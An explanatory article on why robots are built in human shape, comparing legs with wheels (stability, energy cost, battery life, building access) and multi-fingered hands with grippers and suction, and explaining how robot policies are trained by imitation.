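# Why robots are built in human shape, and what that choice means for generalization

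## What a humanoid robot is and how robots learn tasks

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and a viewpoint at head height, arranged like a person's. A bipedal humanoid walks on two legs, while a wheeled humanoid has the same kind of upper body on a wheeled base. Companies in Asia, America and Europe are developing both kinds as general-purpose machines, mostly for factories and warehouses at first and for homes later. These humanoids compete with specialized machines, such as welding arms and parcel sorters, which are built for one task or a narrow family of tasks. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineers' association IEEE, counted over 160 humanoid models from more than 120 companies.

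There is no settled definition of a humanoid robot. The draft *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it strictly, as a robot "with body, head and limbs, looking and moving like a human". A note explains that moving includes both travelling on the lower limbs and handling things with the upper ones, so the definition, read literally, excludes wheeled robots. The industry uses the term more broadly. Of the 91 or so new humanoid models in the first half of 2026, 44 had wheels, 41 had two legs and six had some other arrangement, according to trade-alliance figures cited by 李 (2026) in *具身智能的“形态之争”*, a Chinese article on the contest between body forms. Wheeled models outnumbered bipedal ones for the first time.

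Prather and Keller's study group declined to define "humanoid". Requiring any one feature, such as legs or a head, would exclude machines that most people would call humanoid, while accepting any human-like feature would include nearly everything and make the category useless to a buyer or a safety inspector. A 2019 textbook that DeHart (2025) quotes in *What Makes Humanoids Different?* also finds no accepted definition. It argues from purpose that a robot that must use people's tools, talk with them and touch them safely will end up looking like a person. Much of the dispute between advocates and sceptics is about that inference.

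### Body plan, range of movement, appearance

"Human-like" can refer to a robot's body plan, range of movement, or appearance, and people often defend a claim about one with evidence about another. Body plan is the arrangement of parts, such as a torso with an arm on each side, cameras above them, and perhaps legs below. Range of movement is what the joints can do, which determines which of a person's motions the robot can make. Appearance is the impression the robot makes on someone looking at it.

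A seated android with flesh-like skin looks human but may be able to do very little. Digit, Agility Robotics' two-legged robot, has most of the human body plan, yet Brian Heater (2025), in *How Human Does a Humanoid Robot Need to Look?*, found its design as much insect as human and at first doubted that it qualified as a humanoid. Appearance still matters. In DeHart's slides, which adapt a published model of anthropomorphism, people observe how a robot is shaped, moves and communicates, then credit it with thinking or wanting, and then apply norms to it, which are shared expectations about what one may, must or must not do in a situation.

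Boston Dynamics' Atlas is shaped like a human but can move in ways a human can't. When the company unveiled the electric version in 2024, it promised a machine not "constrained by a human range of motion", as Silicon Republic reported. The hips, wrists and neck turn through a full 360 degrees, according to Futurism's *Joint Break*. Boston Dynamics lists the product version with a reach of 2.3 metres, a maximum lift of 50 kilograms and 56 degrees of freedom (DoF), the number of independent movements that a hand, arm or body can make. ISO's draft vocabulary reserves the term for the six variables that fix a body's motion in space, but roboticists commonly use it to count joints.

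The study group's example scales, which run from 0 to 4, are more useful for classifying real robots than the word "humanoid". The manipulation scale depends on how many arms a robot has, how many DoF each arm has, and whether two arms can work in the same space. The mobility scale depends on the support polygon, the area of floor enclosed by the robot's points of contact. A level 1 robot keeps its centre of mass above a fixed support polygon, so it remains standing when the power goes off. Level 2 robots have to balance actively, level 3 robots also take steps, which moves the polygon, and level 4 robots can use their limbs to hold on to things such as a handrail. Any robot that must balance relies on dynamic stability, meaning that it stays upright only by continuously correcting itself, as a walking person does.

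| Machine | Manipulation | Mobility | Body plan | Range of movement | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed industrial arm | 2 | 0 | One arm, no body | Unlike a person's | Machine |
| Wheeled mobile manipulator (Stretch) | 2 | 1 | One arm on a base | Unlike a person's | Machine |
| Wheeled humanoid (Galbot S1) | 4 | 1 | Human above the waist | Two-armed reach, no steps | Partly human |
| Bipedal humanoid (Figure's robots) | 4 | 3 | Human throughout | Close to a person's, by the company's account | Human outline, hard shell |
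| Electric Atlas | 4 | 3 | Human throughout | Beyond a person's at hips, wrists and neck | Human outline, less so in motion |

Stretch, also from Boston Dynamics, only unloads trailers. The company says the second generation can handle up to 1,000 cases an hour, though the rate depends heavily on the weight of the cases and how regularly they are stacked, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics a conçu Stretch Gen 2 pour des performances fiables* (2026). Galbot's S1, which has two arms and a torso, also handles cases. At a 2026 trade show in China, it lifted, carried and stacked 30-kilogram crates.

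A robot's place on the scales can change with its parts. In November 2026 Boston Dynamics replaced an Atlas robot's feet with wheels, and the robot balanced on one wheel and landed a spinning jump on the first attempt, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026). The company calls the robot a research platform and will not sell it.

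### From WABOT-1 to the companies of the 2020s

Rodney Brooks recounts in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that engineers at Waseda University in Tokyo worked on walking mechanisms in the mid-1960s and built WABOT-1, an early full humanoid, in the early 1970s. Brooks started building humanoids himself at MIT in 1992. His present company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he expects the current wave of humanoids to fail at dexterous tasks.

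Honda began building walking machines in the late 1980s and unveiled ASIMO in October 2000. It updated ASIMO several times but kept it as a technology demonstrator until retiring the line in 2022. Sony showed a small humanoid, QRIO, in 2003 but never sold it. Rethink Robotics, which Brooks founded in 2008, sold thousands of its simpler Baxter and Sawyer robots to factories. Neither could walk and Sawyer had only one arm, but Brooks counts both as humanoids.

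The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) then funded a harder test, the Robotics Challenge, which ran from 2012 to 2015. It required robots to do complex jobs in dangerous, damaged places that people had built. The best teams in a simulated round in June 2013 received six hydraulic Atlas robots, the forerunners of today's electric model, and the finals took place in June 2015. The contest produced no product, but it trained people such as Jerry Pratt, who led the second-placed team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. He later joined Figure, which the entrepreneur Brett Adcock founded in 2022. IEEE Entrepreneurship's *Figure Promises First General-Purpose Humanoid Robot* reports that Figure hired more than 40 engineers in about a year, many of them with experience of humanoids.

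Prather and Keller attribute the sudden growth in humanoid companies to small, powerful computers, better batteries and progress in AI. Progress in AI also changed how engineers get robots to do tasks. An ordinary industrial robot runs a task program, a list of motions that someone wrote or recorded by guiding the arm from position to position. The new companies mostly train their robots instead.

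### Clearing a table

A robot running a task program could clear a table after dinner if every plate sat in the same spot each evening. A policy is a learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements many times a second, so it can respond to a plate that someone has pushed aside.

The most common way to train a policy is imitation learning, in which people provide examples and training adjusts the policy to reproduce them. An operator clears the table by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation), perhaps by moving a second pair of arms that the robot's arms copy. At each moment *t*, the computer stores what the robot sensed, *o*ₜ, and the movement the operator commanded, *a*ₜ. Training then searches for the policy *π* that minimizes the average difference between *π*(*o*ₜ) and *a*ₜ. This calculation doesn't measure whether the table gets cleared. The policy reproduces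 movements that fit situations like those in the recordings, and it may go badly wrong in other situations.

The recordings also lack information about force and touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says the usual method is to record a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. According to Holson, the operator feels no force at the robot's wrists and no touch, and can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them. From videos, he guesses that the robots are precise to within one to three centimetres. That is enough to fold a towel or pick up a bread basket. A wet wine glass that starts to slip is harder to handle, because the camera may show the slip too late and the recordings don't include what the operator's own fingertips would have felt.

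A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a model of images and text. It takes in camera views and a request in ordinary language, such as "put the cups in the sink", and outputs movements. Figure's *Helix*, announced in 2025, divides this work between two networks. A large one, with 7 billion parameters, interprets the scene and the request seven to nine times a second and compresses the result into a string of numbers. A much smaller one, with 80 million parameters, combines those numbers with fresh camera images and issues movements 200 times a second for the 35 DoF of the upper body, including individual fingers. Figure uses two networks because a model that can interpret many kinds of request runs too slowly to steer a hand, while fast policies can interpret little.

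Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperated work. Another model labeled each clip with an instruction that would have led to the recorded action. The company reports that its robots then picked up thousands of household items absent from the training data, and that a robot told to "pick up the desert item" picked up a toy cactus. Its announcement doesn't include a success rate.

Helix controls only the upper body. A bipedal robot that leans across the table also needs a whole-body controller, a fast low-level policy that keeps it balanced while it carries out the requested movements.

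A robot's embodiment is its shape, joints, hands, sensors and strength. The embodiment gap is the set of differences between the body that produced the training data and the body that must act. With teleoperation the gap is small, because the robot's own arms made the recorded movements. The gap is wider with egocentric video, which a person films from their own viewpoint, usually with a head-mounted camera. Someone clearing a table may hook three mugs on the fingers of one hand and steady them with a thumb. A gripper, a simple robot hand that usually has two parallel fingers that open and close, cannot do that. Engineers deal with part of the gap through retargeting, which converts recorded human movement into movements that a given robot can make. Some also train one policy on data from several different bodies, which is called cross-embodiment training.

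A robot generalizes when it succeeds in places, with objects or on tasks that its training data did not cover, and these three kinds of generalization are easy to confuse. The same chore in a neighbour's dining room, with different lighting and a lower table, is a new scene. A square plate or a gravy boat in the familiar room is a new object. If the owner asks the robot to lay the table after months of clearing it, that is a new task, even though the room and the crockery have not changed. Helix's test items were new objects, so success with them is only weak evidence that it would succeed in an unfamiliar house or at a new chore.

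A robot can also clear the table competently but break a norm or a safety constraint. It might take a plate from a guest who has put the fork down for a moment, which breaks a norm, or swing an arm too fast past a child's face, which breaks a safety constraint. A safety constraint is a limit on force, speed, distance or action meant to prevent injury or damage.

### One body for many jobs, and a body that learns from people

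The case for the human shape rests on two claims. The first is that one body can do the work of many machines. Brooks quotes Figure's chief executive, Adcock, who describes a choice between "millions of different types of robots", each doing one task, and "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". The general interface is the human body plan. Proponents argue that stairs, door handles, shelves and screwdrivers already fit it, so a workplace can be automated without being rebuilt. The strongest version of this argument is about design effort. Engineers would develop one machine very well instead of many adequately, and each new job would require only training.

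Adcock's choice between one body and a million leaves out the middle ground. A robot can be general without being human in shape, and a few dozen designs might cover the same work. At a London conference in 2025, Nicolas Heess of Google DeepMind predicted that general-purpose robots "will come in all shapes and sizes". Heater, who reported the remark, thinks a robot no longer needs five-fingered hands to count as a humanoid, and that legs are becoming optional too. The Chinese article on body forms gives the example of forklifts, which cannot climb stairs but are still used in warehouses. Even the industry's own federation, in IFR's *Humanoid Robots* (2025), accepts that our surroundings suit the human body but expects humanoids to complement existing robots, not replace them. Brooks goes further and predicts that people will one day call machines with wheels, three arms or suction cups humanoid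 robots. If he is right, a forecast that "humanoids" will do most manual work could come true without showing that the human shape was the right choice.

The other claim is that a robot with a humanlike body can learn from people. Figure argues that humanoids have an advantage over other robots because "their perspectives and kinematics mirror our own", which lets them learn directly from everyday video of people. Prather and Keller's study group listed reasons for giving a robot human form, including visual appeal, users' reactions, working in places built for people and copying human abilities. The list does not include learning from human data, though that has become a main argument for the shape.

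How well a robot learns from human examples depends more on its range of movement than on its body plan, and far more on its hands and viewpoint than on its legs. *Genesis AI bets wheels beat legs in the robot race* (Popa, 2026) describes Eno, a wheeled robot whose makers train it with 300-dollar sensor gloves. Galbot goes further, claiming that one of its models can control wheeled, two-legged and four-legged robots. If training transfers between bodies that easily, the human shape loses much of its advantage for learning. Atlas's extra range of movement is not obviously a disadvantage. People can't demonstrate a hip that turns all the way round, but Atlas can still copy human movements within the human part of its range, and its engineers can train the rest in simulation, as they did for the jump on wheels.

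## Legs and wheels in buildings made for people

The hope that one robot could do many jobs rests largely on the claim that buildings already fit the human body. That claim is the first of four reasons for the human shape in RethinkX's *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026), an essay by a think tank that expects robots to take over much human labour. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

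1. People designed buildings, and the things inside them, to suit human bodies.
2. A robot can use a building as it stands only if its body copes with whatever is there, such as stairs, doors and high shelves.
3. A robot shaped like a person copes with all of it, because people do.
4. Robots of other shapes fail somewhere, and altering a building for them is slow and expensive.
5. So the human shape is the quickest way to put general-purpose robots to work.

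Few people dispute that buildings suit human bodies, but it is less certain that they suit human-shaped robots. Someone carrying a box upstairs uses balance, touch and judgement as well as legs, and a robot doesn't get those from its shape. Engineers can work on them, and have made a lot of progress on balance.

Advocates and sceptics of human-shaped robots disagree mainly over the claim that other shapes fail in buildings made for people. That claim is hard to judge for the human body as a whole, because stairs and doorways require different things of a robot.

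| What the building contains | What a body needs to cope with it | Do wheels suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, mezzanines | Legs, or something else that steps | Only if there is a lift |
| Kerbs, the gap between a loading dock and a trailer | A step, large wheels or a plate across the gap | Sometimes |
| Doorways | A narrow body | Yes |
| Door handles, lift buttons | An arm that reaches waist to chest height | Yes |
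| High and low shelves | Vertical reach, from legs that crouch, a waist that bends or a column that rises | Yes |
| Narrow aisles | A small footprint, even with a load held out | Depends on the load |

Only the top two rows have much to do with legs. The rest require a tall, narrow body with at least one arm, which a wheeled humanoid can have. The G1-D, a wheeled humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, carries its upper body on a column. According to Unitree's *End-to-End Platform for Humanoid Robot Data & Training*, the column adjusts the robot's height from 1.26 to 1.68 metres, and the waist bends forward up to 135 degrees. The column rises at about 60 millimetres a second, so the full range takes seven seconds, while a person stands up from a crouch in one or two. This slowness limits the robot much less than stairs do.

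### The wheelchair test

Many buildings already have to accommodate wheelchairs. In the United States, the Access Board's *Americans with Disabilities Act Accessibility Standards* set the dimensions. A doorway on an accessible route must have a clear width of at least 32 inches (815 mm), and the route must be at least 36 inches (915 mm) wide, except at short narrow points. A new threshold may be no higher than half an inch (13 mm). A ramp may rise no more than 1 inch for every 12 inches of horizontal distance, and no more than 30 inches (760 mm) before a level landing.

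The rules also help with doors. Handles must be between 34 and 48 inches from the floor, and an ordinary interior door must swing open under a push of 5 pounds (22.2 newtons). An advisory note favours handles that work with a closed fist or a loose grip, which would also suit a simple gripper. The larger G1-D has a footprint of 525 by 570 millimetres, so it could pass through a minimum-width doorway with 245 millimetres to spare, even with its longer side across the opening.

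At a slope of 1:12, a floor three metres up needs 36 metres of ramp, split into four runs with landings between them. In practice, the accessible route between floors is therefore a lift, and a wheeled robot has to use it too. This works in a hospital, but less well in a warehouse where a steel staircase leads to the mezzanine.

The access rules also have gaps, including in places where robots would work. They apply when someone designs, builds, extends or alters a building, as the U.S. Access Board explains, so an unaltered old building may still have steps at the entrance. The current version became mandatory for new and altered facilities on 15 March 2012, according to WBDG's *Guide to the ADA*, and replaced standards from 1991. In employee work areas, equipment may narrow the route below the normal width if the work requires it. The law does not cover most private houses, many of which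 have stairs.

Robots without a human shape can mostly work in modern shops, offices and hospitals, but they often fail in houses and older industrial sites. RethinkX accepts in its essay that wheels may already be cheaper than legs for a robot in a flat, single-storey warehouse, though it expects the human form to dominate for at least the next decade.

### Tipping over

A narrow robot fits through doors but falls over more easily, so a wheeled robot can only be so narrow before it becomes useless for lifting.

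A robot whose centre of mass lies above its support polygon is statically stable and needs no power to stay upright. A biped in mid-stride depends on dynamic stability and falls if the power fails, which is a safety problem.

Static stability has a limit, and it takes only a line of algebra to find. Take a robot of mass *m* whose base extends a distance *b* from the middle to the edge, with its centre of mass at height *h*. If the base accelerates sideways at *a*, inertia tends to rotate the robot about the edge with a turning moment of *m·a·h*. Gravity resists with a moment of *m·g·b*. The robot begins to tip when the two are equal:

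*a* = *g·b/h*

The mass cancels out, so a heavier robot is no safer unless the extra weight is low down. For *b* = 0.25 m and *h* = 0.9 m, the limit is 9.81 × 0.25 / 0.9, or about 2.7 m/s². At the G1-D's top speed of 1.5 m/s, a robot braking that hard would need about 0.4 m to stop. When the robot brakes on its way down a 1:12 ramp, the slope lowers the limit by about 0.8 m/s², to 1.9 m/s².

Those figures are for a robot carrying nothing. Suppose the same robot weighs 80 kg and holds a 30 kg crate 0.7 metres in front of the middle of its base and 1.2 metres above the floor. The combined centre of mass moves forward by 30 × 0.7 / 110 = 0.19 metres and rises to 0.98 metres. It is then 0.06 metres behind the front edge of the base, and the tipping limit drops from 2.7 to about 0.6 m/s², so the robot could fall over during a fairly gentle stop.

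Melonee Wise was chief product officer of Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, when she argued in Axios' *Robot industry split over that humanoid look* that the point of a humanoid is that it is "more dynamically stable". People shift their weight when they pick up something heavy, and a humanoid can do the same. An arm on a mobile base can't, she said: "it's like I'm a little teapot and you become very unstable."

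A biped standing still usually has a smaller support polygon than a wheeled base, so it is less stable by the static measure. Unlike a rigid wheeled base, though, it can lean back against the weight of a crate or put a foot forward, moving its centre of mass and support polygon relative to each other as the load changes.

Widening the base enough to get back to 2.7 m/s² with the crate held out would make the robot in the example too wide for an 815-millimetre doorway. The base would need to extend about 0.46 metres from the middle, or 0.93 metres across. Alberto Rodriguez, director of robot behaviour for Atlas at Boston Dynamics, says in John Koetsier's interview *Boston Dynamics* that if nobody knows in advance where the arm will reach, the base has to be large in every direction. A robot with two legs can choose which way to spread them and stay thin the other way, which lets it squeeze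 into the tight spaces common in factories and warehouses.

There are simpler ways to keep the robot stable, though. It could pull the crate in over its base before moving off, or drive more slowly while carrying something. A heavy battery near the floor would also help by lowering the centre of mass. If the unloaded robot's centre of mass were at 0.5 metres instead of 0.9, the acceleration limit would be 4.9 m/s². And if the robot only ever lifts from the front, its base can be long and narrow, so it can fit through doors lengthwise.

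Michael Cicco, chief executive of Fanuc America, which sells industrial robot arms, told Axios that people have legs because they must cope with an endless variety of terrain, whereas in a factory, "even if it's a million things, it's still a finite number". For most factory chores he would put an arm on a wheeled base. Ali Raja of ABB, another maker of industrial arms, also favours combining arms with mobility and sees no practical use in which humanoids add much value. Both companies have a commercial interest in this view, as Agility has in legs, but Cicco's reasoning holds up for any job whose loads and reaches an engineer can list beforehand. Wise's argument is stronger when nobody can make that list, which is the situation general-purpose robots are supposed to handle.

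*X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares feet and wheels on one robot, a 1.3-metre, 30.7 kg humanoid built by researchers in Hong Kong and at the robot maker Agibot. Its feet are wheels lying flat, and turning the ankles sets them upright so that it can roll. The robot resisted pushes and heavy loads better on its feet when standing still, but it was steadier on wheels when moving, because each footstep shakes the body and hands. These results support Wise on lifting in place and Cicco on carrying. They don't settle the matter, because the robot has only two wheels and must balance on them. A four-wheeled base would have been a stronger alternative to feet.

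Rodriguez also disputes the idea that legs are complicated. He says a base that can move in any direction usually has four wheels, each with one motor to drive it and another to steer it. That makes eight motors, "almost the same as you have on two legs". But Ning and colleagues describe a conventional humanoid leg as having six joints, so a pair needs about twelve motors. The G1-D's wheeled base needs only two degrees of freedom, because a robot with two independently driven wheels can turn on the spot. It can't slide sideways, but many jobs don't require that.

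His better argument is that some places look flat but aren't. A machine that unloads trailers has to cross the gap at the dock, and a factory may turn out to have a mezzanine. He adds that balance and walking are "actually not that difficult anymore". If he is right, the remaining objection to legs is their energy use, where measurements are less favorable to them.

### The energy cost of walking

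Engineers compare ways of moving by their cost of transport, *P*/(*m·g·v*), where *P* is power, *m* is mass, *g* is gravitational acceleration and *v* is speed. This is the energy used per unit of weight and distance, and because the units cancel, a small robot and a large person can be compared directly. A 60 kg robot that draws 500 watts while walking at one metre a second has a cost of transport of 500 / (60 × 9.81 × 1), or about 0.85.

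Published values aren't always comparable, because *P* can mean several things. Some researchers measure the power drawn from the battery, which includes what the computers use and what the motors lose as heat. Others count only the mechanical work at the joints. When X2-N walked at its fastest setting, the mechanical figure was 0.90 and the battery figure was 1.65. Figures for people count the energy the body uses, and they vary too. *Recent Advances in Bipedal Walking Robots*, a review of the field, gives about 0.2 for walking, while *Linking Gait Dynamics to Mechanical Cost of Legged Locomotion* gives about 0.41 for a slow walk at one metre a second, of which mechanical work accounts for only 0.05.

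| Who or what is moving | Cost of transport | Energy counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 0.2 to 0.41 | Energy the body uses | *Recent Advances in Bipedal Walking Robots*; *Linking Gait Dynamics to Mechanical Cost of Legged Locomotion* |
| Cassie, a pair of robot legs without arms, at 1 m/s | 0.7 | Total power | *Recent Advances in Bipedal Walking Robots* |
| ASIMO at 1.5 m/s | 2 | Not specified | *Recent Advances in Bipedal Walking Robots* |
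| X2-N walking, set to 0.4–1.0 m/s | 1.0 to 1.7 | Battery | Ning and colleagues |
| X2-N rolling with straight knees, same settings | 0.3 to 0.7 | Battery | Ning and colleagues |

The survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) puts the cost of transport, the energy used to move a unit of weight a unit of distance, above 0.7 for today's humanoids and at 0.2 for people. The main reason for the gap is how the robots walk, not inefficient motors. According to the paper *Minimally Actuated Walking*, ASIMO's motors were at least three to five times as efficient as mammalian muscle, yet walking could take the robot well over ten times as much energy as it takes a person. Brooks points to tendons, above all the Achilles tendon, which store energy and return it on the next step. Most current humanoids have stiff legs instead, and use powerful motors to add energy whenever they start to lose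 their balance.

X2-N gives the fairest comparison of legs and wheels because the body, battery and computers are the same in both modes. Ning and colleagues had it travel 160 metres at each setting, back and forth along an eight-metre strip of flat indoor floor. Set to one metre a second, it drew 173 watts walking and 111 watts rolling with its knees straight. The published costs of transport differ much more, at 1.65 for walking and 0.32 for rolling, because the robot walked slower than the set speed. Its energy and power figures imply a walking pace of about a third of a metre a second. The fivefold gap therefore overstates the penalty for legs at equal speed, while the power gap probably understates it, since walking faster would have drawn more power.

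Simulation suggests that a humanoid moving at one metre a second uses about half as much mechanical energy on inline skates as it does walking. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) reports a mechanical cost of transport of 0.326 for skating and 0.665 for walking at that speed. Below half a metre a second, walking used less energy. The skating robot also struggled to turn on the spot, which matters in an aisle.

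Engineers can still reduce the energy that walking takes. Simple mechanical legs can walk down a gentle slope without a motor, and *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) applies this old observation to training. The researchers trained a simulated G1, Unitree's small biped, with gravity tilted by up to five degrees, so that early in training it was in effect always walking downhill. Then they gradually removed the tilt. At speeds from 0.5 to 2 metres a second, the final policy used 6.8 to 15.2 percent less mechanical energy per unit of weight and distance than one trained without the tilt. On the physical robot, the saving was 16.3 percent when they also trained the policy to match recorded human walking. Without the recordings it was 4.5 percent, too small to distinguish from the variation between trials. These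 savings are useful, but wheels would still use much less energy on a flat floor.

The inefficiency of walking matters more the farther a robot travels. X2-N drew 74 watts while standing, mainly for its computers and electronics. A robot that spends most of its shift at a bench uses extra energy for walking during only a few minutes of each hour. Electricity is also cheap. A robot drawing 500 watts uses half a kilowatt-hour each hour, which costs a few cents in much of the world. The main drawbacks of inefficient walking are the weight of the battery and the time the robot spends away from work.

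### Two hours or six

The legged G1 runs for about two hours on a 9 amp-hour battery, according to RoboStore's reseller listing, *Unitree G1 Robotic Humanoid*. Unitree gives about six hours for the wheeled G1-D with a powered base, but most of the difference comes from a second, 30 amp-hour battery in its chassis. The standard G1-D, which has only the 9 amp-hour battery and no drive motors in its base, also lasts about two hours.

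So the extra hours come mainly from a larger battery, which wheels make practical. The G1-D weighs about 80 kg with a powered base and 50 kg without one. A biped would have to lift much of that additional weight at every step, which would require bigger motors that use more energy. On a wheeled base, that weight sits near the floor, which lowers the centre of mass and makes the robot harder to tip over.

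Swapping batteries partly solves the problem. IDC, a market research firm, reports in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) that teams at the 2026 humanoid half marathon in Beijing used packs that can be changed while the robot stays on. A robot that runs for two hours on a charge would need three swaps in an eight-hour shift, which is tolerable if it can change its own battery but a nuisance if a worker has to walk over each time.

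### Wheels under a human upper body

A wheeled humanoid keeps the arms, torso and head-height cameras of a legged one but cannot climb stairs. That matters little in a factory on one level, which helps explain why wheeled models have overtaken bipedal ones among new releases. Unitree, best known for robots with legs, now sells the upper body of its larger H2 humanoid on a fixed base, a hand-pushed chassis or a self-driving chassis, all for industrial and commercial work.

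The sales figures are more mixed. *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) reports IDC's estimate that bipeds brought in 66.3 percent of humanoid revenue in 2025. But buyers used them mostly for guiding visitors, shop assistance, entertainment, education and research, and in several of those uses the legs are part of the appeal. Customers wanted wheeled humanoids for collecting training data, manufacturing and warehouse work, where mobility and cost mattered more than a complete human form. Even in the first half of 2026, only 13 percent of the more than 22,000 humanoids shipped went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehousing and logistics, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Total revenue is therefore poor evidence about which body works better in factories and warehouses.

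Some engineers want robots to have both legs and wheels. The Atlas experiment of November 2026 aimed to combine rolling on flat floors with stepping over obstacles. Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026) describes it as a mix of conventional motor control and learned control of the whole body. X2-N goes further by switching between feet and wheels without anyone swapping parts. In tests under its full weight, it switched from feet to wheels in all 30 attempts and from wheels to feet in 27 of 30, taking about two seconds each way. Ning and colleagues attribute the failures to causes including mechanical wear, overheated joints and low batteries. Repeated locking also wore down the ankle parts, and screws worked loose. The design puts a wheel, a lock and a moving joint where the robot takes the hardest impacts, so a factory would want to see it survive many thousands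 of switches before relying on it.

Apptronik, a Texas company that makes humanoids, holds a middle position that many in the industry might accept. Koetsier reports that the company thinks wheels do most of the job but legs have "a higher ceiling". The evidence about buildings seems to roughly support this. Wheels suit the flat, modern and well-marked places where robots will probably work first, while legs remain useful in houses and on awkward industrial sites, provided they become reliable enough for people to want them there.

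In September 2025, Brooks predicted that humanoids would get "wheels for feet, at first two, and later maybe more", and that within about fifteen years nothing below the waist would look much like a human leg. His company makes wheeled robots, so he has a stake in the outcome, but the first part of his forecast is already coming true.

Legs are much less certain to disappear. IDC forecasts that shipments of wheeled humanoids will grow by around 120 percent a year up to 2030, and those of full-size bipeds by more than 95 percent. Over five years, those rates would multiply wheeled shipments by about 50 and bipedal ones by at least 28. IDC expects the whole market to grow by nearly 95 percent a year, so full-size bipeds would at least keep their share, and wheeled models would take share mainly from smaller machines.

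## Human-like hands, simple grippers and tools made for people

Legs or wheels bring a robot to its work, but its hands determine what it can do there. The argument for human-like hands resembles the one for legs. People designed drills, scissors and door keys for their own hands, so a robot with similar hands could use these objects without modification. A simple gripper has one degree of freedom, while a single human finger has about four.

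### What fingers add

A rigid object can move in six independent ways, shifting along three axes and turning about three. A simple gripper can only open and close, so once it is holding a knife, the arm has to make every other movement. This is fine for lifting a box or wiping a table, but it becomes a problem when the knife sits at the wrong angle in the gripper.

A hand with several fingers can correct an object's angle without letting go. Friction lets each fingertip push on the object in three directions, straight in and two ways sideways. Two fingertips can't stop the object from turning about the line between them, though soft pads resist the turning weakly. Three fingertips that don't lie in a line supply nine components of force. Six of these balance any push or twist on the object, and the other three set how hard the fingers squeeze. If each finger has three joints, the hand can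 also shift or turn the object slightly in any direction. Turning it a long way with the fingertips alone takes a fourth finger, so that three can hold the object while one moves to a new spot.

People pick up a screwdriver by the fingertips and then, without thinking, roll it into the fist, a movement roboticists call regrasping. Many tools also need some fingers to hold them while another works them, as when one finger pulls the trigger of a drill. A gripper with thin jaws might open and close scissors from inside the loops, but it would have no other finger to keep the blades from swinging.

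Fingers also feel slip. A gripper that squeezes an object of mass *m* with force *N* on each side holds it only if 2*μN* is at least *mg*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. A one-kilogram jar with *μ* = 0.5 needs about 10 newtons on each side, or about 25 if the jar is wet and *μ* falls to 0.2. A person doesn't need to know *μ*, because nerve endings in the fingertips pick up the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slide, and the grip tightens. A robot without that sense has to squeeze hard enough for the worst case, which can damage soft objects such as ripe peaches.

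Boston Dynamics showed a new hand for Atlas on 1 October 2026. It has 13 degrees of freedom, four in the thumb and three in each of three fingers, up from seven in the previous version, according to the Korean newspaper report *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고* (김, 2026). In the company's video, Atlas fits a bit into an electric drill, grips the handle and presses the switch to bore a hole in wood. It also turns a small nut onto a bolt and spins a drumstick within its hand. The video does not show how often the hand succeeds at these tasks.

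The hand has no little finger. Rodriguez says the engineers spent a day with their own little fingers immobilized before deciding that a fifth digit wasn't worth the extra parts, power and repairs. According to Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human*, three fingers may be plenty for a factory, but Figure and other companies that want to sell household robots think they need more.

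### Why industry uses jaws and suction

Engineers developed parallel-jaw grippers in the mid-1960s, and these are still the dominant robot hand. Brooks notes that the German company Schunk sells over 1,000 varieties. In September 2025 he wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industrial use.

The strength problem comes from leverage. Pressing with 50 newtons at the tip of an eight-centimetre finger requires a torque of 50 × 0.08 = 4 newton-metres at the base joint, and a motor that strong is hard to fit into a knuckle. A parallel gripper has room for one larger motor that drives both jaws through a screw, while guide rails take the bending load.

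A suction cup can hold an object by one flat face, so it can take a box out of a tight stack, where fingers would have no room. Its maximum pull is the difference in pressure between the room and the inside of the cup, times the cup's area. If that difference is 60 kilopascals, a cup five centimetres across pulls with about 118 newtons, enough in principle to hold 12 kilograms. Brooks adds that soft shipping packages and suction cups have evolved together, because cups grab such packages faster than any other method.

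Robots with simple hands also already work reliably without a script. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found warehouse picking to be the clearest example of commercial manipulation. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks goods ranging from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls for a person when it can't handle something. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that such deployments are more than 99 percent reliable.

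A factory robot can also work without a hand. A welding arm carries a torch where the hand would be, and an engineer can bolt a screwdriver to a robot's wrist. Being able to use tools made for people matters most when one robot has to use many of them.

### How robot hands are built and how they wear out

Engineers drive jointed fingers with rigid linkages, motors at the joints, or tendons, which are cables that connect the joints to motors elsewhere. 杨 (2026), in *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月*, a Chinese newspaper report, says that the industry has not settled on one method. Tendons allow slim fingers with many joints, because the motors can sit in the forearm. Tesla uses tendons in its humanoid, Optimus. The Decoder's *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors* reports 22 degrees of freedom in the hand and three more in the forearm, which houses all the actuators.

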